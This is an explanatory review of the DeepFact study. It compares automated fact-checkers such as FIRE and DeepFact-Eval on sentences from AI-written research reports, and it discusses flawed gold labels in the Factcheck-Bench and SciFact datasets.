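AI agents can write "deep research" reports, which combine many sources to answer a specialist question. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether existing checkers could verify such reports. Their test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports in five fields, including public health and control theory. The researchers inserted errors into 120 of the sentences.

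Huang and colleagues adapted FIRE to check whole sentences as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 extracts the atomic claims from a sentence.
2. FIRE judges each claim.
3. If any claim is false, the sentence is contradictory. If none is false but at least one lacks enough evidence, the sentence is inconclusive. Otherwise, it is supported.
4. For the final scores, contradictory and inconclusive sentences both count as unsupported.

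They list "not enough evidence" among FIRE's verdicts, so they may have changed its prompts.

All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1. DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own system. GPT-Researcher, which they used as a checker, is an agent for writing research reports. The last column is estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences recognised | Unsupported sentences caught |
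|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 77% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | 61% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 75% |

FIRE was the most accurate of the four claim-by-claim checkers, but none of them did well. About 60% of the sentences are supported, so a baseline that accepted every sentence would be at least as accurate as FIRE, though it would catch no errors, while FIRE caught more than half.

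The rule for merging verdicts probably lowered FIRE's score, because a sentence is marked unsupported if FIRE wrongly rejects even one of its claims. On FacTool-QA, FIRE with GPT-4o recognised 88% of true claims. If it did equally well here, made its errors independently and judged four claims per sentence, it would recognise 0.88⁴, or 60%, of the supported sentences, close to the 58% it achieved. Huang and colleagues do not report the number of claims per sentence, so the calculation only shows that merging could have a large effect.

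Reliance on snippets is another likely cause. A sentence in a research report may summarise a whole paper or compare several, so no single passage states the same thing. Huang and colleagues found that checkers which rely on snippets often labelled a sentence unsupported when the search failed. GPT-Researcher instead accepted sources that were only roughly on the same topic.

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to put the sentence in context. It then writes up to five search queries, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries omit. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can repeat the process once. It gives a single verdict on the sentence, so it needs no merging rule.

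The test does not show which of these differences matters most. FIRE did much better on short scientific claims, scoring 81% to 83% accuracy on SciFact in the biomedical study. DeepFact-Eval scored 84.6% on a similar set of SciFact claims, though the models and claims were not the same. The small gap suggests that scientific subject matter is not FIRE's main difficulty with research reports. It more likely struggles with sentences that depend on context or on several documents.

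DeepFact-Eval costs an estimated $1.16 per sentence at December 2025 prices, so checking 300 sentences in a report would cost about $350. Checking related sentences in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per sentence but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Specialist claims are also hard for people to label. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields and included hidden test sentences with known answers. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. They then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three AI agents in turn and revised their labels when an agent had the better argument. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

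The last two agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may favour it over FIRE and the other checkers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can adapt a benchmark to the agents involved, and plan more expert reviews to correct this.

They also ran DeepFact-Eval on 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, with the labels simplified in the same way as for FIRE. It disagreed with 36 gold labels. Here are three examples:

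- "Abacus computing doesn't need large amounts of energy" has the label "false", although an abacus needs no electricity.
- "China's Olympic success has been remarkable since 1980s" is also labelled "false", but what counts as remarkable is a matter of opinion.
- "Lawson was first established in 1975" has the label "true". This fits the Japanese company, but the Lawson brand goes back to an American dairy shop from 1939.

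The paper's appendix attributes 32 of the 36 disagreements to problems with the label or the claim, which would put DeepFact-Eval's corrected accuracy at 98%. The main text gives 93%, which implies that only about 22 of the disagreements had such problems. Between 11% and 16% of the sampled claims are therefore doubtful, enough to affect the ranking of Loki, FIRE and competing systems on Factcheck-Bench, where scores differ by only a few points.

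Huang and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, were judging their own system, so their review may be somewhat generous to it. They also looked only at cases where the system disagreed with the labels.

SciFact has a different problem, which is that its labels are based on particular research abstracts rather than the whole literature. For example, it labels as "true" the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, based on a study that found no convincing link with common variants of the gene. But the same abstract mentions a rare mutation that was more frequent among patients, and geneticists regard CHEK2 as a breast cancer risk gene.

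DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from SciFact's labels in 29 cases, and in 12 of these the supplied abstract did not justify the label. In another, newer research contradicted the label. The study in the dataset matches the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events, but a 2024 study with a longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. FIRE could therefore lose a point for finding the newer study.
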